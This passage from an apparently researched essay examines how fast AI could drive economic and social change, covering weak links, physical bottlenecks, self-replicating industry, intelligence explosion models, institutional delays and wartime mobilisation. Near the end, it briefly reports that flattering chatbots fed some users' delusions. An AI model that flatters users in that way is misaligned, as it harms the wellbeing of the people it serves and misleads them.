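These figures assume that the same number of people keep doing the remaining tasks, but automation would free everyone else to help with them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, if all workers moved to the last 5% of tasks and did them equally well, the limit would rise from 3.6 times today's output to 72 times, enough for 16 years of growth at 30%. An accountant would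 need time to become an electrician, so the true limit would be lower at first and rise as people retrained.

Jones and Tonetti do allow workers to move in their simulations of the future, and growth still accelerates slowly. In one simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have in American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, so the model stops being useful at that point.

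They estimated the past rate of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement." Halving that rate cuts their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The simulations also assume that AI continues a historical pattern, either the economy's or the computer industry's. Bayesian Investor objects to this assumption in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

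*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links, but both groups accept the formula's main implication. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If machines never do, growth slows to the rate at which people improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) concludes that the large gains will come late because people must first automate the vast majority of the links. It adds that harm may come sooner, since damaging a single link can break a chain.

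### Why physical projects take so long

A step can be slow because of physics (including biology), because something is in short supply, or because it needs someone's permission. Most projects involve all three. The durations below are approximate and date from the early and mid-2020s.

| Step | Typical time | Physics or biology | Shortage | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 6–8 years from first human test to approval | Diseases and side effects take time to appear | Patients, trial sites | Ethics approval, regulator's review of 6–12 months |
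| Chip factory | About 2 years in Taiwan, 3–4 in the United States | Construction, then about 3 months to make each chip | Lithography machines, specialist builders | Building and environmental permits |
| Power plant | About 1 year for solar, 2–3 for gas, 5–10 or more for nuclear | Construction and testing | Gas turbines, with waits of several years | Choice of site, safety licences |
| Grid connection | About 5 years in the United States | Building lines and substations | Transformers, engineers | Queue for grid studies, rights to cross land |
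| Mine | 15 years or more from discovery to production | Drilling to map the ore, moving rock | Finance, equipment, skilled workers | Environmental permits, local consent |
| Robots | 1–2 years for a new factory; world output of about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024 | Machining and assembly | Precision gears, motors, machine tools | Safety certification |

Physics sets a firm minimum length for some medical trials, as in the earlier example of a drug to prevent dementia, but it explains much less of the delay elsewhere. Companies build chip factories in Taiwan in about half the time they need in America, even though concrete sets equally fast in both places. A mine takes fifteen years to open, but construction takes perhaps two or three of those years. The rest goes on exploration, raising money and getting permits.

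There are three main ways around a slow step. The first is to run many projects in parallel. Running ten trials at once gives ten results, but the first arrives no sooner. The second is to redesign the step, as some AI companies have done by putting gas turbines next to their data centers instead of waiting for a grid connection. The third is to replace it. A country that can't wait ten years for a reactor can build solar farms and batteries, and manufacturers can often use aluminium where copper is scarce.

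Each of these workarounds can run into another shortage. Companies that avoided the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power then had to wait for turbines. AI engineers could design a turbine factory in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to cast the blades, and the casting firms have their own backlogs.

Binder argues that mining can't hold growth back much because it makes up only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would matter little. The argument is good for long-run costs but weaker for sudden shortages. In 2021 carmakers built millions fewer cars than planned because they lacked chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. If production needs twice as much copper in two years and new mines take fifteen to open, the shortage will limit production until people find a substitute or open mines faster, even though copper is a small share of costs.

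The ultimate limits are further away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow 1,000-fold and urban land about 100-fold. If efficiency didn't improve, an economy growing 30% a year would reach the land limit in about 18 years and the energy limit in about 26. That is soon by historical standards, but explosive growth could transform the world before then.

### Machines that build machines

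If robots could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants they depend on, the physical economy could reproduce itself without human labor. Writers on AI call this an industrial explosion. Binder estimates its speed from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumes that AI can do all the work, adds the cost of the robots and chips it would need, and calculates the fastest such an economy could grow with 2017 production methods.

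| Assumption | Binder's doubling time |
|---|---|
| Economy reinvests all it can | About 1 year |
| Same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Economy reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| Economy stops burning fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

These rates are similar to those in *AI 2040* and *A History of the Future*, where output or robot numbers double about once a year or faster. They are well above the 27% from reinvesting 80% of output in Jones and Tonetti's economy, largely because Binder's economy makes machinery, materials and energy instead of houses and restaurants. Binder's estimate is for physical output, and he doesn't convert it into GDP. He finds that the estimate would hardly change if robots and chips cost ten times as much. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

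It may seem odd that construction delays matter so little when some of them last for years. The reason is that a growing economy doesn't wait for one factory to finish before starting the next. Suppose that each year machines make enough to start building new machines equal to a fraction *b* of the existing stock, and that the new ones take *T* years to finish. The stock then settles into growth at a continuous rate *g*, where

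*g* = *b* × e^(−*gT*).

If the stock would double every year without any delay, *b* is 0.693, and the formula gives these results:

| Delay before new machines work | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 2.7 years | 29% |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 16% |

Even if everything took four years to build, growth would be close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth. A ten-year delay would rule out explosive growth but still allow growth faster than China's in its best decades. Both estimates assume that every input can expand. If one can't, it will limit how far the economy can grow, however short the other delays are.

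Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, and total production takes several years to double. Prices of physical goods initially rise as investors compete for machinery and builders. People might see higher prices and more factory jobs before any sign of abundance.

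All of this depends on AI being able to control robots as well as people control their hands. Binder thinks that any AI able to do every remote job could control robots this well, and that hardware hasn't been the main obstacle for decades. Surgeons and underwater crews already do skilled work through remote-controlled machines. But those machines are expensive and people maintain them, so they are better evidence that robots can do delicate work than that robots can build and repair each other cheaply.

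Governments could also slow the build-out by refusing permission. Binder replies that the factories could go almost anywhere, so one willing country would be enough to start. That country would still need imported chips and lithography machines, which only a few companies make, so a handful of governments could delay it considerably if they agreed to.

### Diminishing returns and automated research

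In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond makes a different objection. He argues that Davidson's and Erdil and Besiroglu's results follow almost automatically from assuming that inputs can accumulate without diminishing returns. Growth eventually fades if doubling the machines and AI workers slightly less than doubles output, but the model goes to infinity if output slightly more than doubles. Hammond thinks real economies have diminishing returns, and cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years.

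Erdil and Besiroglu had allowed for this. They used an estimate from Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort improves technology by a factor of about 2^0.32. If doubling the other inputs raises output by a factor of at least 2^0.68, then doubling everything at least doubles output, and growth doesn't slow down. Hammond replies that the 0.32 exponent comes from human research at today's scale, and that it would probably fall towards zero if there were vast numbers of AI researchers.

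He also argues that a gain in one industry needn't carry over to the rest. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but customers tire of pizza, and knowing how to make it doesn't help much with hamburgers. Hammond expects AI to produce a series of S-curves that add up to a dramatic but temporary acceleration. He finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30%, even with cheap fusion power.

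Researchers have since tried to measure diminishing returns in AI itself. The key number is *r*, the number of times AI's research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates, because each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Hammond and Davidson both co-wrote the paper.

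Limited computing power and long training times could also easily slow AI progress. Testing ideas takes computing power, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that limit mixed. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and they have no direct evidence of how much such waits would slow progress.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how growth changes when there is a minimum generation time, his term for the time one round of improvement takes. In an old thought experiment, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If every round takes at least three months, speed remains finite at any finite time.

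Growth would still be extremely fast. With a three-month minimum, computing speed would be 32 times its starting level after four years and would then grow 16-fold every year. Showing that some step must take a minimum amount of time therefore rules out infinite growth, but it doesn't show that change will be gradual.

The papers disagree about how likely an explosion is. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in one industry helps the others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds self-sustaining acceleration in only 49% of simulations. In that model, AI has to get better at new research tasks and cheaper to run on old ones, and neither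 can make up for the other. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against the 1 required. Returns for efficiency are 1.07, but the plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52 includes values below 1.

Explosive progress in software also needn't lead to explosive economic growth. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation could still slow it down. Hammond can therefore take an intelligence explosion seriously and still doubt that GDP will grow by 30% a year.

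### What would change each side's mind

People who expect explosive growth should become much less confident if AI did nearly all office work for several years while output kept growing at about 3%. They should look especially at pay and prices in the jobs people still did. If electricians' wages soared and firms still couldn't hire enough electricians after years of retraining, weak links would be the likely cause of the slow growth. Long waits for power and machinery would also suggest weak links, if they persisted where governments were trying hard to shorten them.

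The income that goes to owners of computers could help show whether bottlenecks are holding growth down. Jones and Tonetti find evidence that this income shrinks as computing gets cheaper. If it rose for years while prices kept falling, AI would probably be taking over new tasks faster than its falling cost reduced the value of the tasks it already did. Income is a better measure than spending because investors can spend heavily on data centers that never earn the money back.

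In Tadepalli's model of research, knowing how fast AI's efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other factors combined. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies have much of the data needed to measure these gains. Chan and colleagues want governments to require the companies to report it, along with how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers.

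The industrial explosion would be the easiest to see. A factory in which robots made most of the parts for more robots, with hardly any people, would remove many doubts about whether machines can copy themselves. Rising machinery prices would be weaker evidence, because Binder expects them as the start of a boom and a sceptic expects them as the sign of a shortage. In the few years after prices rise, Binder expects production to catch up and then double repeatedly, while the sceptic expects prices to stay high.

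## Do institutions and generations set a minimum time for social change?

A company that can't get a building permit in one country can build its factory in another, but people have to change their courts, schools and habits where they are. Some writers conclude that social change takes a minimum time, which better technology can't shorten. History can support the weaker claim that such change has usually been slow, but past slowness doesn't show that anything stops people from going faster.

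### Why people might set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI methods, applications and adoption as separate stages. Companies discover problems when people use a product and go back to improve it, so the stages have to repeat many times.

Each round of practice and correction takes longer when mistakes can do more harm. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, where losing harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but this took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay: developers have to wait for failures to happen before they can learn from them, and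 people may not want to try a system that still has bugs.

Organisations also add delays. Much of a firm's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, and privacy concerns may stop the firm from sharing the rest. Two insurers can buy the same AI model on the same day, but each has to find out for itself which claims the model gets wrong.

AI may also speed up steps that aren't causing the delay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that earlier technology has often already sped up the tasks that AI is good at, so the remaining delays lie elsewhere. In competitive fields such as law, the gains can cancel out. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write longer arguments, the judge has more to read and the case may end later.

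Narayanan and Kapoor intend their argument to hold however fast capabilities improve. Evidence for or against it therefore has to come from how people and organisations behave, not from whether a new model is impressive or disappointing.

In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues sort views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many AI company leaders expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. People at the opposite extreme treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

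Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability, but they also want serious reform, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Anyone who wants to reform a slow institution must believe that it could be faster. So although they forecast slow change, their position doesn't commit them to a minimum time.

A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI need not follow the path of earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to the logic, but it gives no reason to expect the effects to accelerate later. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle this dispute because the two sides disagree mainly about how technology has changed society in the past.

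### Electrification and adoption lags

The usual historical example is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* cites David's figures that by about 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

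Factory buildings were part of the reason owners were slow to switch to electric power. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with belts driving machines on several floors at the same speed. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little because they kept the same belts and floors. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this often required a new building, new jobs and different training. Many waited because their old factories still worked.

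David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, when factories had reorganised around electricity. By 1920, electric motors supplied about half of factory power, whereas a straight-line projection from the first two decades would have given about 10%. So electrification took a generation, but its slow start also made the later change easy to underestimate.

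Adopting AI doesn't require replacing a building, so the cost of scrapping old equipment is a weaker reason for delay than it was in 1900, when factories were switching to electricity. AI users may still have to redesign jobs, which also took time in those factories.

International comparisons also show long delays. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average delay of 41 years across 139 countries.

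These averages measure how late a technology arrives in a country, and many of the countries were poor or lacked the necessary roads and power lines. They don't mean that a rich country needs 40 years to absorb an invention. The delay has also shrunk, from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of that drop may only reflect how recent the newer technologies are, since nobody can yet observe a 50-year delay for something invented in 2005.

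Fink and colleagues find that even after technologies arrive, developing economies use them 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converge by an average of 4% a year, which halves a gap in 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Because the delay has changed this much, it is hard to treat as a constant of human nature.

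### Do people change their minds, or do generations replace them?

Changes in belief might have a firmer minimum time than changes in technology. If adults never changed their minds, public opinion could move only through cohort replacement, as older people died and younger ones took their place. If people entered the adult population at 20 and left it at 80, about a sixtieth of adults would be new each year. Even if every newcomer supported a reform and everyone who died had opposed it, support would rise by only about 17 percentage points in a decade. Going from 25% to 75% would take at least 30 years, or 60 years if support were 50 points higher among newcomers than among those who died.

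Better medicine would slow generational replacement. If people lived to 150, as in the future Amodei imagines, adulthood would last 130 years instead of 60, and replacement would happen at less than half its present rate.

Whether this limit applies depends on how firmly adults hold their views. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), using General Social Survey data from Americans who were interviewed three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Suppose a woman supports a policy in the first interview and opposes it in the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should usually match the second. If she was only reacting to the week's news or answering carelessly, her third answer is just as likely to match the first.

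Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results varied but overall fitted settled views better than active updating, because most changes didn't last. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues.

This is good evidence that adults' views are usually stable, but each person took part for only about four years. If 1% of people switched permanently to the same side each year, the change would be hard to detect in four years but would move opinion by more than 20 points in 25. The study also can't show how people would respond to a much larger shock, such as losing their profession to a machine.

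Science offers a different test, because its leaders have unusual influence over what others work on. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths gain acceptance when their opponents die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). From nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died while still active in research, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leaders had lived.

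After a leader died, former collaborators published less in the speciality, while scientists who had never worked with the leader published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were especially likely to be highly cited. The researchers conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a living leader.

An 8% increase is modest, so the deaths of leaders can't explain most scientific change. Outsiders moved in within a few years, too soon for them to have been children when the leader died. They already had the ability and needed an opening. A leader's long career can therefore delay change in a field for decades, but the field might change within a few years once the leader leaves or outsiders find another way in.

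### Fast changes within one generation

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States shows that adults can change their minds in large numbers. In Gallup's polls, it rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, a gain of 43 points in 25 years. In the simple model above, replacement would account for 21 of those points if newcomers were 50 points more supportive than the people they replaced. The rest would have to come from people who changed their views. Dawn Baunach analysed survey data from 1988 to 2010 and also found that changes of mind explained most of the shift.

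The law on same-sex marriage changed faster than public opinion. Massachusetts became the first US state to allow same-sex couples to marry in 2004, and the Supreme Court extended the right nationwide eleven years later. The change in opinion took a quarter of a century, though it is considered rapid. This case shows that social change doesn't require a generation to die, but it gives little support to the idea that deeply held views could shift as far in three years.

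Governments can fall much faster. In early June 1989, Communist parties ruled Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania. By the end of December, they had lost their monopoly on power in all four. The dissident playwright Václav Havel became president of Czechoslovakia six weeks after the first mass protest there.

The political economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why the East European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. People had hidden their real opinions, and each would protest only after enough others had. Suppose ten workers all dislike the government. The first will protest alone, the second will join one other person, the third will join two, and so on up to the tenth, who will join nine. All ten end up protesting. If the second worker had also needed to see two others first, the first would have protested alone, and a group with nearly the same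 opinions would have looked mostly obedient.

The opinions behind the revolutions of 1989 had built up over decades, so the revolutions are better evidence that politics can change suddenly than that beliefs can. Beliefs also changed slowly afterwards. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007) that East Germans still wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did, and estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear.

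Writers who imagine a future with steady politics therefore have to assume more than stable opinions. If they expect AI to leave many people frightened or out of work, they would also have to explain why none of those people act together in response.

### Three kinds of institutional delay

Institutions can be slow because a rule requires a waiting period, because they have more work than they can handle, or because the people who have to agree on a decision disagree.

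| Cause of delay | Example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 15 days' notice of a public meeting; a four-year presidential term | Changing the rule |
| Workload | A court with more cases than its judges can hear | More staff, faster work or fewer cases |
| Disagreement | An arms treaty that some governments don't want | Compromise, new events, or going ahead without the objectors |

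Delays set by a rule look the most like a true minimum because they have a definite length. But people can change the rules, sometimes quickly. Amending the US Constitution normally requires approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1971, when almost everyone agreed and paid attention, the states took 100 days to ratify an amendment lowering the voting age to 18. Congress sent the states another amendment in 1789, which makes changes to Congress's pay wait until after an election, and they didn't finish ratifying it until 1992. The procedure was essentially the same, so it can't explain the difference between 100 days and 202 years.

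A modest change in capacity can sharply change delays caused by workload. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year but receives 1,100, and already has 3,000 waiting. A new case waits about three years, and the queue keeps growing. If the court could decide 1,500 cases a year, it would clear the backlog in seven and a half years. At 2,000, it would take three years and four months. AI could help with much of this work, if judges and governments allowed it to, but it could also make claims easier to file. If capacity and new cases both doubled, the queue would grow by 200 cases a year instead of 100.

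Disagreement has no fixed length. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

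Diplomats didn't need 13 years to write a text, although Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed the pace on his profession, saying "Diplomats are very slow." The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. If each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be only 28%. A government that wants to develop these weapons freely also gains from every year without rules, so faster translation, drafting or legal advice wouldn't change its vote.

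Countries can sometimes get around such a block. In 1996, members of the same convention failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate one separately, and fourteen months later, in December 1997, 122 of them signed it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The supporters got a treaty quickly by going ahead without the countries whose weapons mattered most. Leaving out such countries would be a serious loss in a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

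The Geneva talks are therefore a good reason for a writer to imagine slow arms control among rival powers. They are much weaker evidence of how long a country would take to change its school curriculum or unemployment benefits, because a parliamentary majority can usually make those changes alone. The claim that institutions are slow is too general to justify assuming the same pace for both.

### AI adoption in 2025 and 2026

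People took up generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, faster than they took up personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite survey results in which 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers reached 20% in three years. In a survey reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of working-age American adults used generative AI by August 2025.

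The comparison is uneven in AI's favor, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, because computers were expensive and anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Early use was also light, and their essay puts it at 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age Americans who use generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | 44.6%, August 2024 | 54.6%, August 2025 |
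| American working hours spent using it (Bick and colleagues) | 4.1%, November 2024 | 5.7%, August 2025 |
| EU firms with at least ten workers that use AI (Eurostat) | 13.5%, 2024 | 20.0%, 2025 |

The share of working hours spent using AI grew by 39% in nine months. At that rate, it would double in about 19 months and pass 20% in mid-2028. That would be much faster than electrification, although a survey of hours can't show whether firms have reorganised their work or employees are just doing the same tasks with AI's help.

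Other surveys give much higher figures for organisations. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts adoption at 88% in 2025. Such a figure can include a multinational where only one department uses AI. The US Census Bureau's figure of about 25% includes small shops and counts only recent use. AI has therefore reached most large organisations but isn't yet part of ordinary business.

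Doctors' use of AI is widespread but shallow. The guide by Narayanan and Kapoor describes an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors also have to consider malpractice claims and professional codes, which apply however good the model is.

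The guide also criticises a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, because curious people had rushed to try it and the number had apparently only doubled a year later. The warning was fair in September 2025, but growth hadn't stayed that slow. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that October, which is two more doublings.

AI company leaders have noticed the gap between what their products can do and how people use them. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that, given what is possible, adoption feels "surprisingly slow". He sells AI products, as the newspaper notes, so his impatience alone is weak evidence of slow adoption, and the light use reported in the surveys is better evidence.

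Consumer agents, which can run errands such as booking travel or answering email, are a harder test of the view that diffusion must be slow. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell agents meant to do this. Whether they pass depends on how often people hand over a whole errand without checking each step, which the number of accounts doesn't measure.

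If these agents work reliably, people could benefit from them without learning a new way of working, which would remove one cause of slow diffusion. A family could hand over its travel bookings in an afternoon, but a hospital would still have to settle who was liable for mistakes before handing over its prescriptions.

Some habits have already changed without institutions changing first, since people can confide in a chatbot without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions, and the delusions that some users developed with flattering chatbots, took most observers by surprise. They also note that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the world of 2026 was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about even the direction of its social effects. A writer who assumes private life will stay the same because laws change slowly is relying on the wrong evidence,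 since friendship, courtship and religion can change as soon as enough individuals behave differently.

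## How fast have institutions moved in wars and emergencies?

Emergencies are better evidence than ordinary delays of how fast institutions can move, because people drop their other work and governments will pay far more to save time. The usual example is the American economy in the Second World War.

### American mobilisation, 1940–1945

| Year | Growth of real output | Federal purchases as share of output | Military aircraft built |
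|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8% | 6.6% | 6,028 |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 14.8% | 19,445 |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 34.2% | 47,675 |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 44.1% | 85,433 |
| 1944 | 7.9% | 44.6% | 95,272 |
| 1945 | −1.0% | 38.3% | 45,377 (to August) |

The growth rates are official figures from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, the shares are from FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, and the aircraft numbers are from the military statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*. Federal purchases include some civilian spending. War production alone rose from 2% of output before the war to 40% in 1943, according to the historian Tassava.

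Aircraft production more than tripled in 1941, then grew 2.5-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944. Someone who assumed the 1941 growth rate would last three more years would have expected about 650,000 aircraft in 1944, nearly seven times the actual number. The number of aircraft understates the later growth because more of them were large. Factories built 61 heavy bombers in 1940 and more than 16,000 heavy and very heavy bombers in 1944. Growth slowed partly because the armed forces had enough aircraft, and officials cut programmes in 1944 while factories still had spare capacity.

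Shipyards also sped up quickly. Each yard's first Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, took more than six months from laying the keel to delivery, according to a University of Houston course page. By late 1943 a ship took thirty days. One Californian yard launched a ship in under five days (SS John W. Brown, *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*), but that was a publicity stunt with parts prepared in advance. Economists long credited the improvement to practice, but Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that at one of the largest yards it coincided with more machinery per worker and a higher risk of dangerous cracks in the ships.

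Car plants were slower to convert. In 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that carmakers build aircraft, but company executives and many officials rejected the idea. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, dates the first modest cuts in car production to August 1941 and the complete stop to 22 February 1942. According to Tassava, the car companies did not contribute substantially to aircraft production until 1943. That was about a year after the last car was built and more than two years after Reuther's proposal.

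### The years before Pearl Harbor

The United States began preparing nearly three years before it entered the war in December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and where popular accounts often begin. In January 1939 President Roosevelt asked Congress for at least 3,000 more military aircraft, and by April Congress had agreed, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. British and French orders then had an even larger effect. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the same history, they roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines and brought peak production forward by as much as a year. Shipyards also started early. *Relative Efficiency of Shipyards Building Liberty Ships* records that the government ordered 312 Liberty ships between March and May 1941.

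A dispute over profits and taxes took up much of the time. In June 1940, days after France fell, Congress lowered the limit on aircraft makers' profits from 12% to 8%, and the manufacturers refused to sign contracts. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for only 33. The dispute ended in October, when Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years instead of sixteen to twenty.

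Construction took even longer. By Pearl Harbor, none of the combat aircraft plants the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943.

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, stresses that barely 5% of US defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war, and only one in twelve of the aircraft, came before Pearl Harbor. This is compatible with a long lead time, because the designs, orders and building sites came years before most of the weapons. Field dates the peak of economic mobilisation to November 1943, which was 23 months after Pearl Harbor but 58 months after Roosevelt's request to Congress.

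The government took almost as long to organise itself. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, dates this process from August 1939, when the first planning board met, to May 1943, when Roosevelt created the agency that finally supervised the whole effort. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, explains that the early boards had no real power over companies or the armed forces. The War Department had drafted four mobilisation plans in the 1930s, but its planners assumed that work would begin on the day war was declared.

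Some emergencies don't make institutions move faster. When the United States joined the First World War, the war had lasted 32 months and American factories had already taken large orders from the French and British. Yet American troops fought largely with French and British munitions, according to *Industrial Mobilization*.

### The bomb, the vaccine and German reunification

| Case | Start | Decision | Result |
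|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 11 October 1939: Roosevelt receives a warning about atomic bombs | 9 October 1941: he approves an urgent programme | 16 July 1945: first test |
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | 11 January 2020: Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 15 May 2020: US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 18 December 2020: US emergency authorisation |
| German reunification | 9 November 1989: Berlin Wall opens | 18 March 1990: East Germans elect parties that want quick union | 3 October 1990: one state |

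The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 45 months from decision to result. Before the decision, a small committee with little money had studied the question for two years. Nobody knew which method of making the nuclear fuel would work, so the army built plants for several at once. By Tassava's figures, the project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

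The vaccine's timeline shows most clearly which steps people could speed up. Moderna, an American company, worked with government scientists who had already studied related coronaviruses, so the team could design the vaccine almost as soon as they saw the virus's genome.

| Step in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|
| Genome to finished design (13 January) | 2 |
| Design to first volunteer (16 March) | 63 |
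| First volunteer to start of the large trial (27 July) | 133 |
| Start of the large trial to first result (16 November) | 112 |
| Result to authorisation (18 December) | 32 |

If a computer had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days out of 342. Most of the remaining time was spent manufacturing doses, checking safety and waiting for people in the trial to catch the virus. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate vaccines, couldn't make infections happen sooner, but it paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that production and testing overlapped.

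Vaccinating people then became the slow step. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

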